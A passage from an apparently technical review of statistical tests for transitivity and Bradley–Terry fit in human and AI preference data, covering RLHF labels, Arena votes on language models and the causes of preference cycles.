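where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. Setting this equal to 5% gives c = 4.23, and setting it to 1% gives 7.29.

Toyoda proves that the same critical value works for any number of responses. Ten responses form 120 triples, and running 120 tests would normally require a stricter critical value. This test doesn't need one because it confirms WST only if every triple exceeds the critical value. If WST fails, at least one triple violates it, and that triple has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the critical value, so the chance of wrongly confirming WST is also at most 5%.

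Requiring every triple to pass also makes WST harder to confirm in large sets. If three of the ten responses are almost equally good, their sample shares will stay close to one half, and that one triple will usually keep the statistic below 4.23. An exact tie between only two responses does less harm, because if A and B tie but both clearly beat C, WST holds whichever way the tie breaks, and the test can confirm it.

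In 2,000 simulations of the worst case for each setting, with 3, 10 or 15 items and 100 to 900 labels per pair, the test wrongly confirmed weak stochastic transitivity close to 5% of the time. But the theory assumes that every pair has the same number of independent labels, and Toyoda leaves unbalanced and incomplete data to future work.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Toyoda's test uses a number of labels fixed in advance. In *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) proposed an earlier test that collects labels one at a time and stops when the answer is clear. They designed it for algorithms that choose which pair to compare next. Many of these algorithms assume some form of transitivity and return a ranking even if no ranking exists.

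The test represents each response as a point. When one response is far enough ahead of another, the test adds an arrow from the winner to the loser and treats that pair as settled. If the arrows form a cycle, the test stops and reports a violation. If the remaining arrows cannot create a cycle, whichever way they point, it stops and reports that WST holds. With three responses, for example, the test can stop once B has beaten both A and C, because neither result between A and C would create a cycle.

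The required lead depends on h, which the developer has to choose. The test assumes that every preference probability differs from one half by more than h. In Toyoda's comparison of the two methods, h was 0.04. With three responses and a 5% error rate, one response then has to lead the other by 24 labels. If the true probability is 0.60, the lead grows on average by one for every five labels collected, so a pair takes about 120 labels to settle. At 0.55 it takes about 240.

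Stopping early saves the most comparisons when there are cycles, because a single cycle shows that WST fails. Confirming WST requires testing almost all the pairs, at least 13 of the 15 among six responses and 42 of the 45 among ten. In one simulation by Haddenhorst and colleagues, where six options had a consistent order and every majority was 60%, the test needed about 26,000 comparisons, or 1,700 per pair. The count was this high partly because they set h at only 0.01 and drew pairs at random, including pairs the test had already settled.

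Ties violate the assumption behind the sequential test. In the worst case for Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test, which contains two exact ties, the sequential test gave false confirmations far more than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with more labels. Without ties, the sequential test was generally more likely to confirm WST when all majorities were 55%, while Toyoda's test needed fewer labels when they were 65%. Toyoda's test is the safer choice when a developer can afford equal numbers of labels, since two good answers to a prompt can easily be tied.

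Haddenhorst and colleagues also prove that no sequential test of moderate or strong transitivity can both guarantee its error rates and keep the expected number of labels finite in every case. Those conditions compare preference probabilities with one another, and two probabilities can be arbitrarily close even when both are far from one half.

### Bayes factors and the Llama benchmark

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against WST. It compares how well two models predict the data. One model allows only preference probabilities that satisfy WST, and the other allows any. If each model has a uniform prior over the probabilities it allows, the Bayes factor for WST equals the posterior probability of WST divided by its prior probability, both calculated under the unrestricted model.

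For three responses, WST covers 75% of the possibilities. After the 20 labels per pair in the example, this share rises to 95%, so the Bayes factor is 0.95/0.75, or 1.27. Even with unlimited data, it could not exceed 1/0.75, or 1.33. By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3.16 is substantial evidence for a model, and one below 0.316 is substantial evidence against it. Sets of three or four responses therefore cannot provide substantial evidence for WST, since the maximum for four is 2.67. With five responses, WST covers only 12% of the possibilities, and the maximum rises to about 8.5.

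*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied this method to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language models, which are now several generations old. The models chose between gambles from five sets of five, and three of the sets came from Tversky's paper. The researchers worded each choice in six ways, presented each pair in both orders and used ten random seeds. Each model therefore gave 20 answers per pair for each wording, and the ten models made 60,000 choices in all.

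Each of the 300 combinations of model, gamble set and wording had one Bayes factor for WST and one for the mixture of rankings. Only one combination gave substantial evidence against WST, and ten gave it against the mixture of rankings. All 11 violations came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to converse and follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

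The low number of violations does not prove that the models have consistent preferences, because a Bayes factor between 0.316 and 3.16 is inconclusive and does not count as a violation. A model without preferences can also pass. If it always picked the gamble listed first, it would choose each gamble half the time once the researchers combined the two orders. A mixture of rankings fits such even splits very well, so the model would count as transitive. Results from the base versions, which had no extra training, consistently favoured the mixture model, but the benchmark cannot show how much of that came from stable preferences. Song and colleagues also limited every model to a one-token answer, so it could not reason first.

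*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than WST. It used several sets of choices, including Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and rejected the condition for nearly every combination of model and dataset. This rules out Bradley–Terry for those choices, but the majority preferences could still satisfy WST. In random utility models, each choice follows a transitive ranking that varies at random. Mixtures of rankings belong to this family and can violate strong transitivity, so the result does not rule out the whole family, although the paper treats it as evidence against every such model.

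### What RLHF data lack

All these tests work best with data that few RLHF projects collect. The developer needs many independent labels on every pair in a set of responses to the same prompt, and all the labels need to come from one stable population.

Most datasets fail the first requirement because they have only two responses per prompt. In datasets with more, Toyoda's test can't check triples that have a missing pair. A developer can still reject WST by finding a cycle of any length in which every majority is too large to be due to chance. The developer can sometimes also confirm WST, using Haddenhorst and colleagues' reasoning, if no result on the missing pairs could complete a cycle.

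Unequal numbers of labels are easier to handle. If one pair has 150 labels and the others have 100, the developer can discard 50 of that pair's labels at random and run Toyoda's test on the remaining data. This loses information but preserves the test's error rate.

Dependence between labels is a more serious problem, because repeated labels may contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. Ten judgments of a pair by one labeller are not equivalent to judgments by ten labellers. Labels for pairs taken from a single ranking are also dependent, and an AI judge can produce thousands of nearly identical labels. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared the film preferences of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero. They expected each model to give the same answer at least 95% of the time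 when asked about the same pair again. When answers vary so little, 100 calls can make one arbitrary choice look like an overwhelming majority.

The labeller population also has to be the same for every pair. Suppose 80% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other 20% rank them C, B, A. Majorities agree with the first order, so WST holds. But if only people from the larger group judge A against B and B against C, and only people from the smaller group judge A against C, the labels show a unanimous cycle. Collecting more labels in the same way would strengthen the apparent evidence against WST, even though it holds. This could happen if a developer changed contractors between batches or sent different pairs to different specialists. Assigning labellers to pairs at random avoids the problem.

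When most pairs have only one or two labels, a developer can compare the number of cycles in the data with the number in simulated data. Jee and Shaw designed such a check for 200 films, which form 19,900 pairs. Each model made 20,000 comparisons, many of them between films of similar strength, so coverage was uneven. The check takes every set of three films whose three pairs were all compared and calculates the proportion that form cycles. It then simulates the same number of comparisons on the same pairs, once with coin flips and once with probabilities from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulations use the same pairs because close matches produce more cycles by chance.

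If the real data contain many more cycles than the Bradley–Terry simulations, that is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model but not necessarily against WST, because individual labels can form many cycles even when majority preferences follow a single order. If the number of cycles is similar, noise is enough to explain them, but a few could still reflect real cycles in the majority preferences.

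A developer who needs a firmer answer can collect a small test set with the same number of labels for every pair and annotators assigned at random. If the test set includes many prompts, it again matters which hypothesis is the null. When WST is the null hypothesis, testing 1,000 prompts at the 5% level can produce up to 50 false violations on average, even if every prompt satisfies WST. Toyoda's test can support the claim that WST holds throughout the test set without a stricter threshold, but only if it confirms WST on every prompt. A single prompt with three nearly equal responses would usually prevent this confirmation.

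## Testing whether one score per response fits the data

Majority preferences can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST) even when no Bradley–Terry scores fit the preference probabilities. Suppose labellers choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. All three majorities are consistent with the order A, B, C, so WST holds. But under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities imply that labellers choose A over C about 84% of the time.

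Preference data can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST) even if the gaps between scores are inaccurate, and RLHF relies on those gaps. A test of the Bradley–Terry model measures how far the preference probabilities are from the closest probabilities that a set of scores can produce, then checks whether sampling noise could explain the distance.

### Splitting log-odds into scores and cycles

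The log-odds in any set of comparisons divide into a part that scores can express and a remainder that they cannot. Mathematicians call this split the Hodge decomposition. To compute it, we look for the scores r that minimise the sum, over all compared pairs, of

w(A,B) × [L(A,B) − (r(A) − r(B))]²,

where L(A,B) is the log-odds of choosing A over B and w(A,B) is that pair's share of all comparisons. The fitted score gaps are the score part of the log-odds, and the differences left over are the cyclic part. With equal numbers of comparisons, the example gives:

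| Choice | Probability | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |
| Sum around the loop | | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Sum of squares | | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Score gaps cancel around a loop, so the cyclic part contains the whole cycle sum of 1.29, or 0.43 per pair. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds, which total 1.60. The cyclic part contributes 0.55 of that total, or about 35%. The score part alone predicts that labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 70%. They actually do so 70%, 70% and 60% of the time.

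Preference data can have a cyclic part without a cycle among majorities. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show this for three items with evenly spaced scores. If s is the score gap between neighbours and c is the cyclic part per pair, the log-odds of A over C are 2s − c. WST therefore holds as long as s is at least half of c, while strong transitivity requires s to be at least twice c. This means the cyclic part can reach 67% of the total squared log-odds before WST fails, but only 11% before strong transitivity does.

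The split also depends on how often labellers compared each pair, although the cycle sum does not. If they had compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would match that pair more closely, and the cyclic part would be 0.26 for that pair and 0.52 for each of the others.

A Bradley–Terry fit gives slightly different scores from the score part because it matches probabilities instead of log-odds (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*). In this example, both methods put neighbouring responses about 0.42 apart. In the earlier example with p(A,B) = 0.60, p(B,C) = 0.80 and p(A,C) = 0.55, the score part puts B 0.86 above C, and Bradley–Terry puts it 0.77 above.

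With more than three responses, loops overlap. The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus one, so five responses with every pair compared have six independent loops. If some pairs were not compared, part of the misfit may appear only around loops of four or more responses. Okahara and colleagues call this the harmonic part. Four responses compared in a square, without the diagonals, form no triangles, so their whole cyclic part is harmonic.

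Xing converts the cyclic part into a loss of predictive accuracy. When log-odds are small, the best scores' loss per comparison, in natural-log units, is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the example, this formula gives 0.033 bits, close to the exact loss of 0.030 bits. A loss of that size means that the scores give the observed label about 2% less probability, on average, than the true preference probabilities do.

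### Ruling out sampling noise

Even when Bradley–Terry generates the data, sampling noise almost always makes the cycle sum nonzero. For a single triangle, we can compare the cycle sum with its standard error. With n labels per pair, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of 1/[n p(1 − p)] over the three pairs, or 3.7/√n in the example. With 100 labels per pair, the cycle sum of 1.29 is 3.5 standard errors from zero. With 20 labels, it is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be noise. Detecting this violation 80% of the time at the 5% level takes about 65 labels per pair.

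Larger datasets have many overlapping loops and unequal numbers of labels, so Xing uses a parametric bootstrap. It simulates new labels on the same pairs from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, as Jee and Shaw's check on film preferences does, but compares cyclic shares instead of numbers of cycles. The p-value is the proportion of simulated datasets whose cyclic share is at least as large as the real one.

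Another approach is to fit the scores on half the labels and measure the misfit on the other half. Makur and Singh (2025) do this in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, for Bradley–Terry and for other curves that turn score gaps into probabilities. The squared difference between an observed share of wins and a fitted probability would overstate the misfit on average, because it includes sampling noise. Their statistic corrects for this by estimating each squared probability as z(z − 1)/[k(k − 1)], where z is the number of wins in k comparisons. A pair needs at least three labels to contribute.

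*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows how small a misfit such tests can detect. If labellers compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest detectable misfit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling either the items or the labels per pair halves that misfit. With enough data, a test will reject Bradley–Terry for a misfit too small to matter, so a developer should report the size of the misfit along with the p-value.

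### Sparse comparison graphs

Comparing every pair becomes too expensive as the number of items grows. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), researchers then usually assume that the comparison graph is sparse but connected, since a global ranking requires a connected graph. But if the connected graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the comparisons can't be used to test the model, because some set of scores fits every pair exactly.

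In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests for both dense and sparse comparison graphs. Their basic statistic is the sum of squared differences between each pair's average result and its fitted score gap, weighted by the number of times the pair was compared. They designed it for numerical results, such as winning margins in sport. For binary labels, they replace the average result with the share of wins and the score gap with the Bradley–Terry probability.

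Singh and Davidov simulated ten comparisons for each pair of 30 items, with two overlapping cycles built in. Their test, which uses the size of the departures from a one-score model, detected the misfit 82% of the time, while the classical method of counting cyclic triples detected it only 8% of the time. The simulation used numerical results, so power would probably be lower with binary labels, but their approach still has a clear advantage over only counting cycles.

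Unequal numbers of comparisons per pair can hide a violation. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest averaged 2.5. The statistic detected a cycle among those few pairs 11% of the time when computed on every pair, and 68% of the time when computed only on pairs with at least ten comparisons.

In a fixed graph of compared pairs, no scores can exactly fit a loop of four responses with a nonzero cycle sum, even if the graph has no inconsistent triangle. Singh and Davidov's claim that detection requires an inconsistent triangle is therefore too strict for a fixed graph, although their method for very sparse graphs does need many triangles.

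When each pair has at most one numerical comparison, a large residual could be noise or misfit. To tell them apart, the researcher names a small set of suspect items in advance, and the sparse test uses the other items to estimate the noise. With 200 items, six of them suspect, the test detected the built-in cycles 42% of the time when half the pairs had a comparison, and 31% when a third did. Developers rarely know which responses to suspect. Singh and Davidov describe a better test for sparse binary data as an open problem.

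### How well one score per model fits Arena votes

In July 2026, Xing applied the bootstrap to 57,477 Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent loops. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulated datasets (p = 0.008).

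One score per model therefore does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, about a ninth of the loss in the three-response example. Some of that loss is noise, since the likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6 and noise alone would produce an average of about 43, one for each loop. Subtracting the noise leaves about 0.0013 bits, which for two evenly matched models corresponds to a predicted win rate about 2 percentage points from the true one.

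The excess remained significant when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The bootstrap assumes that votes are independent. If some visitors cast many votes, the real data would vary more than the simulations, which could explain part of the excess.

Makur and Singh (2025) also tested Arena votes, starting with the models that had the most votes and gradually adding others. For small groups of models, about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for rejecting Bradley–Terry, compared with about 60% for 21 models. Adding models makes the test more sensitive, so the increase may not mean that the fit gets worse. They also kept the order in which answers were presented, so a tendency to prefer the first answer would count as misfit.

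### Votes between related models

Neither test identifies which pairs the scores mispredict. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to test a prediction from choice theory. The theory predicts that people compare two near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more reliably than the scores imply.

The researchers classified every pair of models before looking at the votes. Two models could be versions of the same model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

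L(A,B) = k × [r(A) − r(B)],

where the multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models and can differ for each kind of related pair. They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 votes, which left 1.14 million votes.

| Relation | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | Direct versus indirect log-odds, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
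| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 1 (reference) | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. The difference corresponds to a cycle sum of about 0.19.

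Because the multipliers are positive, they never change which model a majority prefers. This pattern therefore violates Bradley–Terry without creating any cycle among majorities.

The direct-versus-indirect column comes from a check that does not require fitting scores to the whole dataset. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by their results against those opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, a line fitted to these points has a slope of 1. Unrelated pairs had a slope of 0.99, while related pairs had steeper slopes.

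The result also survived other checks:

- **Ties.** Visitors declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. A model that includes all ties gives multipliers of 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13 for versions, sizes and the same lab. Counting ties as half wins gives 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.
- **Timing.** Arena shows new models more often after launch. Giving each model a separate score for every week barely changed the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.
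- **Prompts.** The multipliers stayed above 1 for coding prompts, other prompts and English prompts. In the newer data, allowing scores to vary across 20 topics did not remove them either.

The 2025 data had only 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers together differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but there were too few votes to establish each one reliably.

The effect was also stronger when two models' answers were more alike on the surface. In the 2025 data, a one-standard-deviation increase in wording similarity raised the multiplier by 12%, and family labels added little further information. In the 2024 data, similarity of formatting was the best single predictor, and family labels still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets.

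### What a correction gains

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether a family-based correction improved predictions of held-out votes. The correction adds six parameters for the decisiveness of votes and the frequency of ties between related models. Plain Bradley–Terry with ties had a loss of about 1.5 bits per vote. The correction reduced this by only 0.0014 bits, and about 95% of the gain came from predicting ties better. For related models, plain scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to zero, and adjusting decisiveness alone roughly halved this error.

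They also tried more flexible models, including a general preference model that uses four parameters per language model and can represent cycles. None of these improved predictions by more than 0.0003 bits per vote overall, and all did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models that were missing from the training data. Any cycles among the language models are therefore too weak or too poorly sampled to help with prediction. The departure from Bradley–Terry that the researchers could measure was in the size of majorities.

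The correction hardly changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. No model moved more than three places. When the researchers estimated the multipliers on older votes and applied them unchanged to newer models, they could not show that this improved predicted win rates.

A lab deciding whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on comparisons with other models were biased by about 2.5 points, however many votes the lab collected.

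### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena shows two answers at a time, so its votes cannot test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Bakshi and colleagues tested it with AI judges. Eight small or older language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, answered 200 Arena prompts. Four judges, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, then chose the best answer from sets of two or three, making 138,400 judgments.

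The test compares two menus of three answers. Both menus include the same two answers, one from model A and one from an unrelated model B. The third answer comes from a close relative of A in one menu, and from an unrelated model of about the same strength in the other. Under IIA, changing the third answer would not change the odds between the first two. If the relative takes votes mainly from A's answer, as "feline" does from "cat" in the earlier example, the odds shift towards B's answer in the menu with the relative.

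Pooled over prompts, the log-odds shifted by 0.10 in that direction (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which raises the odds by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), although two of the four judges showed a clear effect of 0.12. Related models tended to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the pooled shift.

The evidence from human raters is weaker. In PRISM, where people rated up to four answers on one screen, the shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

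### Similarity, attention or pooling

Xing uses almost the same formula as Bakshi and colleagues, in which a multiplier for each pair stretches or shrinks the score gap. They disagree about what determines the multiplier. Xing attributes it to limited attention, which makes people choose less decisively when a difference is hard to notice. Bakshi and colleagues argue that, if so, near-copies should produce less decisive votes, but the Arena data show the opposite.

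This counts against the simplest attention account, but Xing's model does not specify which pairs are hard to judge. Two answers with the same structure may be easier to compare because the reader has fewer differences to weigh. The frequent ties between related models also suggest that visitors often cannot see a difference.

The evidence on coding prompts is mixed. Xing found the largest excess there, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but the excess was not significant (p = 0.088). Xing suggests that code takes more attention to judge. Bakshi and colleagues found slightly smaller multipliers on coding prompts than on others, so similarity between related models does not explain Xing's excess.

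Pooling votes over prompts could produce the same pattern without either mechanism. Let A be a new model, B its predecessor and C an unrelated model. Suppose B scores 2 above C on half of the prompts and 2 below C on the other half, while A always scores 0.4 above B. Bradley–Terry holds exactly on every prompt. Over all prompts, B wins 50% of its votes against C, and A wins 54%. If Bradley–Terry also held for the pooled votes, A would beat B 54% of the time, but it does so 60% of the time. Differences between voters could have the same effect. The checks by topic make pooling over prompts less likely to account for the whole effect, but prompts within one topic can still differ widely.

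### From models to responses

The pooling example also shows why neither Arena study establishes that reward models are wrong. A reward model scores responses separately for each prompt, so it could fit every preference in the example exactly.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the problem may still apply to RLHF, because RLHF often compares two responses sampled from the same model, which are closely related. They tested this on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries of 21,462 posts and articles. Each summary had its own quality score. For two summaries from the same model, the multiplier was 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24).

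The result did not hold when the researchers split the data. The multiplier was 1.02 in the training portion and 1.08 in the validation portion, and both intervals included 1. Labellers also chose less decisively between summaries with more similar meanings, the opposite of the pattern in Arena. The researchers consider the test inconclusive.

A clearer answer would require repeated labels on at least three responses to each prompt. Each prompt's responses would form a separate part of the comparison graph, but Makur and Singh (2025) show that their test still works when the graph is disconnected. A developer could therefore fit scores within each prompt and add up the misfit across prompts, without comparing responses to different prompts.

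## Finding out why a cycle appears and whether it is an error

Several causes can produce the same cycle, and the votes alone rarely show which one did. The cause matters because better labelling removes a cycle caused by carelessness but not one caused by honest disagreement. The table lists six causes and the data that would identify each.

| Cause | What identifies it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
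| Chance | The cycle disappears or reverses as labels accumulate | More labels on the same three pairs |
| Consistent labellers who disagree | Few individuals choose in a cycle | The same people judging all three pairs |
| Mixed prompts | The cycle disappears within each prompt | Votes recorded by prompt |
| One labeller using several criteria | The same person repeats the same cycle, or switches between rankings | Repeated choices, and ratings on each criterion |
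| Limited attention | A near-even vote becomes lopsided when labellers get help | A second round with more time or a fact-check |
| No settled preference | The same person reverses a choice when the item returns or its wording changes | Hidden repeats and rewordings |

Chance is the easiest cause to rule out. If a coin flip decided each comparison, a quarter of triples would form cycles on average. The other causes can occur together.

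### Consistent labellers who disagree

In the Condorcet example, every majority in the cycle is two thirds, although each labeller has a consistent ranking and nobody has made a mistake.

The same pooled votes would also come from a population in which no one has a ranking and everyone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time, independently on each pair.

The difference appears only when one person judges all three pairs. People with rankings never produce a cycle unless they make mistakes, and a mistake on one choice in 20 leads to a cycle about 5% of the time. People without rankings produce one a third of the time. Among 20 labellers, the developer would expect one cycle if they had rankings and made mistakes at that rate, and about seven if they had no rankings.

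If the same people did not judge every pair, the triangle inequality still gives a partial check, because no mixture of rankings can make the three shares around a cycle add up to more than 2.

However, a total above 2 does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives the example of a person who always ranks x above y and y above z, but makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. If the person errs 5% of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 25% of the time on x against z, the shares add up to 2.15.

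### Why many responses make a cycle almost certain

Disagreement of this kind is the subject of Liu and colleagues' theorem on Condorcet cycles. With n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that every labeller has a strict ranking and draws it independently of the others. In one version all rankings are equally likely, and the constants are the same for any number of labellers. The other version uses the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher. There each response has a positive weight between two fixed limits, and the constants depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

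If three labellers each rank the responses independently and at random, at least one majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, because there are more triples in which one can occur. Any given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%, however many responses there are. Four responses contain four triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at most 22%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, of which 6.7 are cyclic on average.

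Real data may differ from the theorem's assumptions in ways that make cycles rarer. Labellers who share instructions and notice the same errors agree more than random rankings do. If the Luce weights of three responses are 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle only 2.5% of the time, and 101 labellers do so less than 0.1% of the time. Developers also usually collect only a few responses per prompt, while the theorem describes what happens as the number of responses grows without limit. Because the weights stay within fixed limits, adding responses crowds them into the same range of quality, so many of the resulting cycles will be among responses that are nearly equal.

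Other departures from the theorem's assumptions would make cycles more common. The theorem assumes that each person is perfectly consistent, and Liu and colleagues argue that people's actual inconsistency strengthens the case against a single score.

They also show that cycles can leave the ranking without a top response. The probability that some response beats every other by a majority falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows, again with the number of labellers fixed. With three labellers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

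### Votes pooled over prompts

A cycle among language models may disappear when the developer separates the votes by prompt. Xing lists pooling across prompts and pooling across annotators as rival explanations for the small cyclic part of Arena votes.

Separating the votes is straightforward when many people judge answers to the same prompts. On Arena, analysts can only group similar prompts by topic.

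A single prompt can combine several questions. "Explain inflation" may come from a child, a student or an investor, and labellers who imagine different users will prefer different answers. A developer can test for this by adding the missing context to the prompt and collecting the votes again. If the cycle disappears for each kind of user, the prompt was ambiguous.

### One labeller using several criteria

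The Condorcet pattern can also occur within one person, with criteria in place of voters. Yu and colleagues describe an AI judge comparing answers on rigour, vividness and richness. If each of three answers is best on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, a judge who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria will always choose in a cycle.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in published results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. It used six measures of performance, including accuracy, running time and output length, and treated three at a time as voters. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a majority cycle among three models. This shows how easily conflicting criteria produce a cycle, but it is weak evidence of how often labellers produce one.

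To find out whether a labeller's criteria conflict, the developer can ask for a rating on each criterion as well as an overall choice. The developer can then ask for the same choices again to see how the labeller combines the criteria. A labeller who changes criteria between days will reverse some choices, while one who applies a different criterion to each pair will repeat the same cycle.

These two explanations can be hard to separate using repeated choices alone, because a person who moves between three rankings also chooses A over B two thirds of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separate them using response times, assuming that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger and that random influences on the preference average out to zero.

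The method counts how often a person has chosen each option within every possible time limit. If A is ahead of B at every limit, then strong leanings towards A are at least as common as equally strong leanings towards B. The person's average preference must therefore favour A, whatever the shape of the noise. If this test puts A over B, B over C, and C over A, no combination of transitive preferences and noise within the model can explain the cycle.

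If first, second and third place are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to the person with three rankings, A is one point ahead of B in two rankings and two points behind in the third. The person therefore chooses A more often but B more quickly. B leads at a short time limit, so the method does not identify a preference for A, which is correct because the average difference is zero. Someone with a stable preference for A who occasionally slips would choose A quickly and B slowly, so A would lead at every time limit.

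Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. Brown and colleagues had reanalysed one of these experiments. Counting only loops of options where the method could establish every preference, 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other were intransitive. In the most common intransitive pattern, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. A labeller might similarly prefer each slightly shorter version of an answer to the one before, but prefer the original to the shortest.

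These results are evidence that some people's intransitivity is more than noise or a change of mind. They do not show how common it is among RLHF labellers, who rarely judge the same pair often enough for the method to work. Reading also takes up much of a labeller's response time. Comparing times within a pair removes the effect of the answers' length, but a labeller who skims on one occasion and reads carefully on another would still distort the result.

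### Hidden rankings in a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which makes its cycles easier to study. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, proposes that these cycles come from several internally consistent rankings. The researchers gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

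Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so pooling over wordings or orders does not fully explain them.

Their model describes each answer in two steps. It first draws one of up to five hidden rankings, with probabilities estimated from the data. Then, with a probability that depends on the ranking, it either picks at random or applies the Bradley–Terry rule to that ranking's scores.

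The researchers checked whether the extra rankings merely fitted noise by predicting choices on pairs they had left out. The mixture generally predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations.

The hidden rankings meant different things in different tasks. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the ranking with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, close to the first human one.

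In the factual tasks, the components reflected confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the dominant one, a discrepancy that no difference in values could justify.

The number of rankings is less certain than their existence. For several models the estimate was between 4 and 5, close to the maximum of 5 that the researchers allowed. In tests on simulated data, their method recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five. They also note that correlated errors across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings, such as matching patterns in the models' written reasoning. The prediction test compared the mixture only with single rankings, so it does not rule out that the preferences themselves are cyclic.

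### Differences that labellers overlook

Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one response is much better in a way few labellers notice. The full formula adds a default tendency to the attention multiplier:

L(A,B) = d(A,B) + b(A,B) × [R(A) − R(B)].

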